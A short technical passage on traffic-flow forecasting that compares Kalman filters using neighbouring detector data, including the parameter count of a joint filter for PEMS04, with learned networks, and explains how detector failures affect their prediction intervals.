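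Kalman filters can also use data from neighbouring detectors, as Okutani and Stephanedes showed in Nagoya. But a joint filter for the 307 detectors of PEMS04 has 47,278 separate noise variances and covariances in Q alone, far too many to re-estimate from a window of recent innovations. An engineer could reduce that number, for example by allowing correlated noise only between adjacent detectors, or could feed the filter just one or two upstream flows.

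Relying on neighbouring detectors also makes a forecast vulnerable to their failures. A filter for a single detector is unaffected when the one upstream breaks down, and it widens its interval when its own data stop. A network that has learned to rely on the upstream detector may instead receive a zero or a filled-in value, and its interval will reflect the missing data only if the training data contained enough similar failures.
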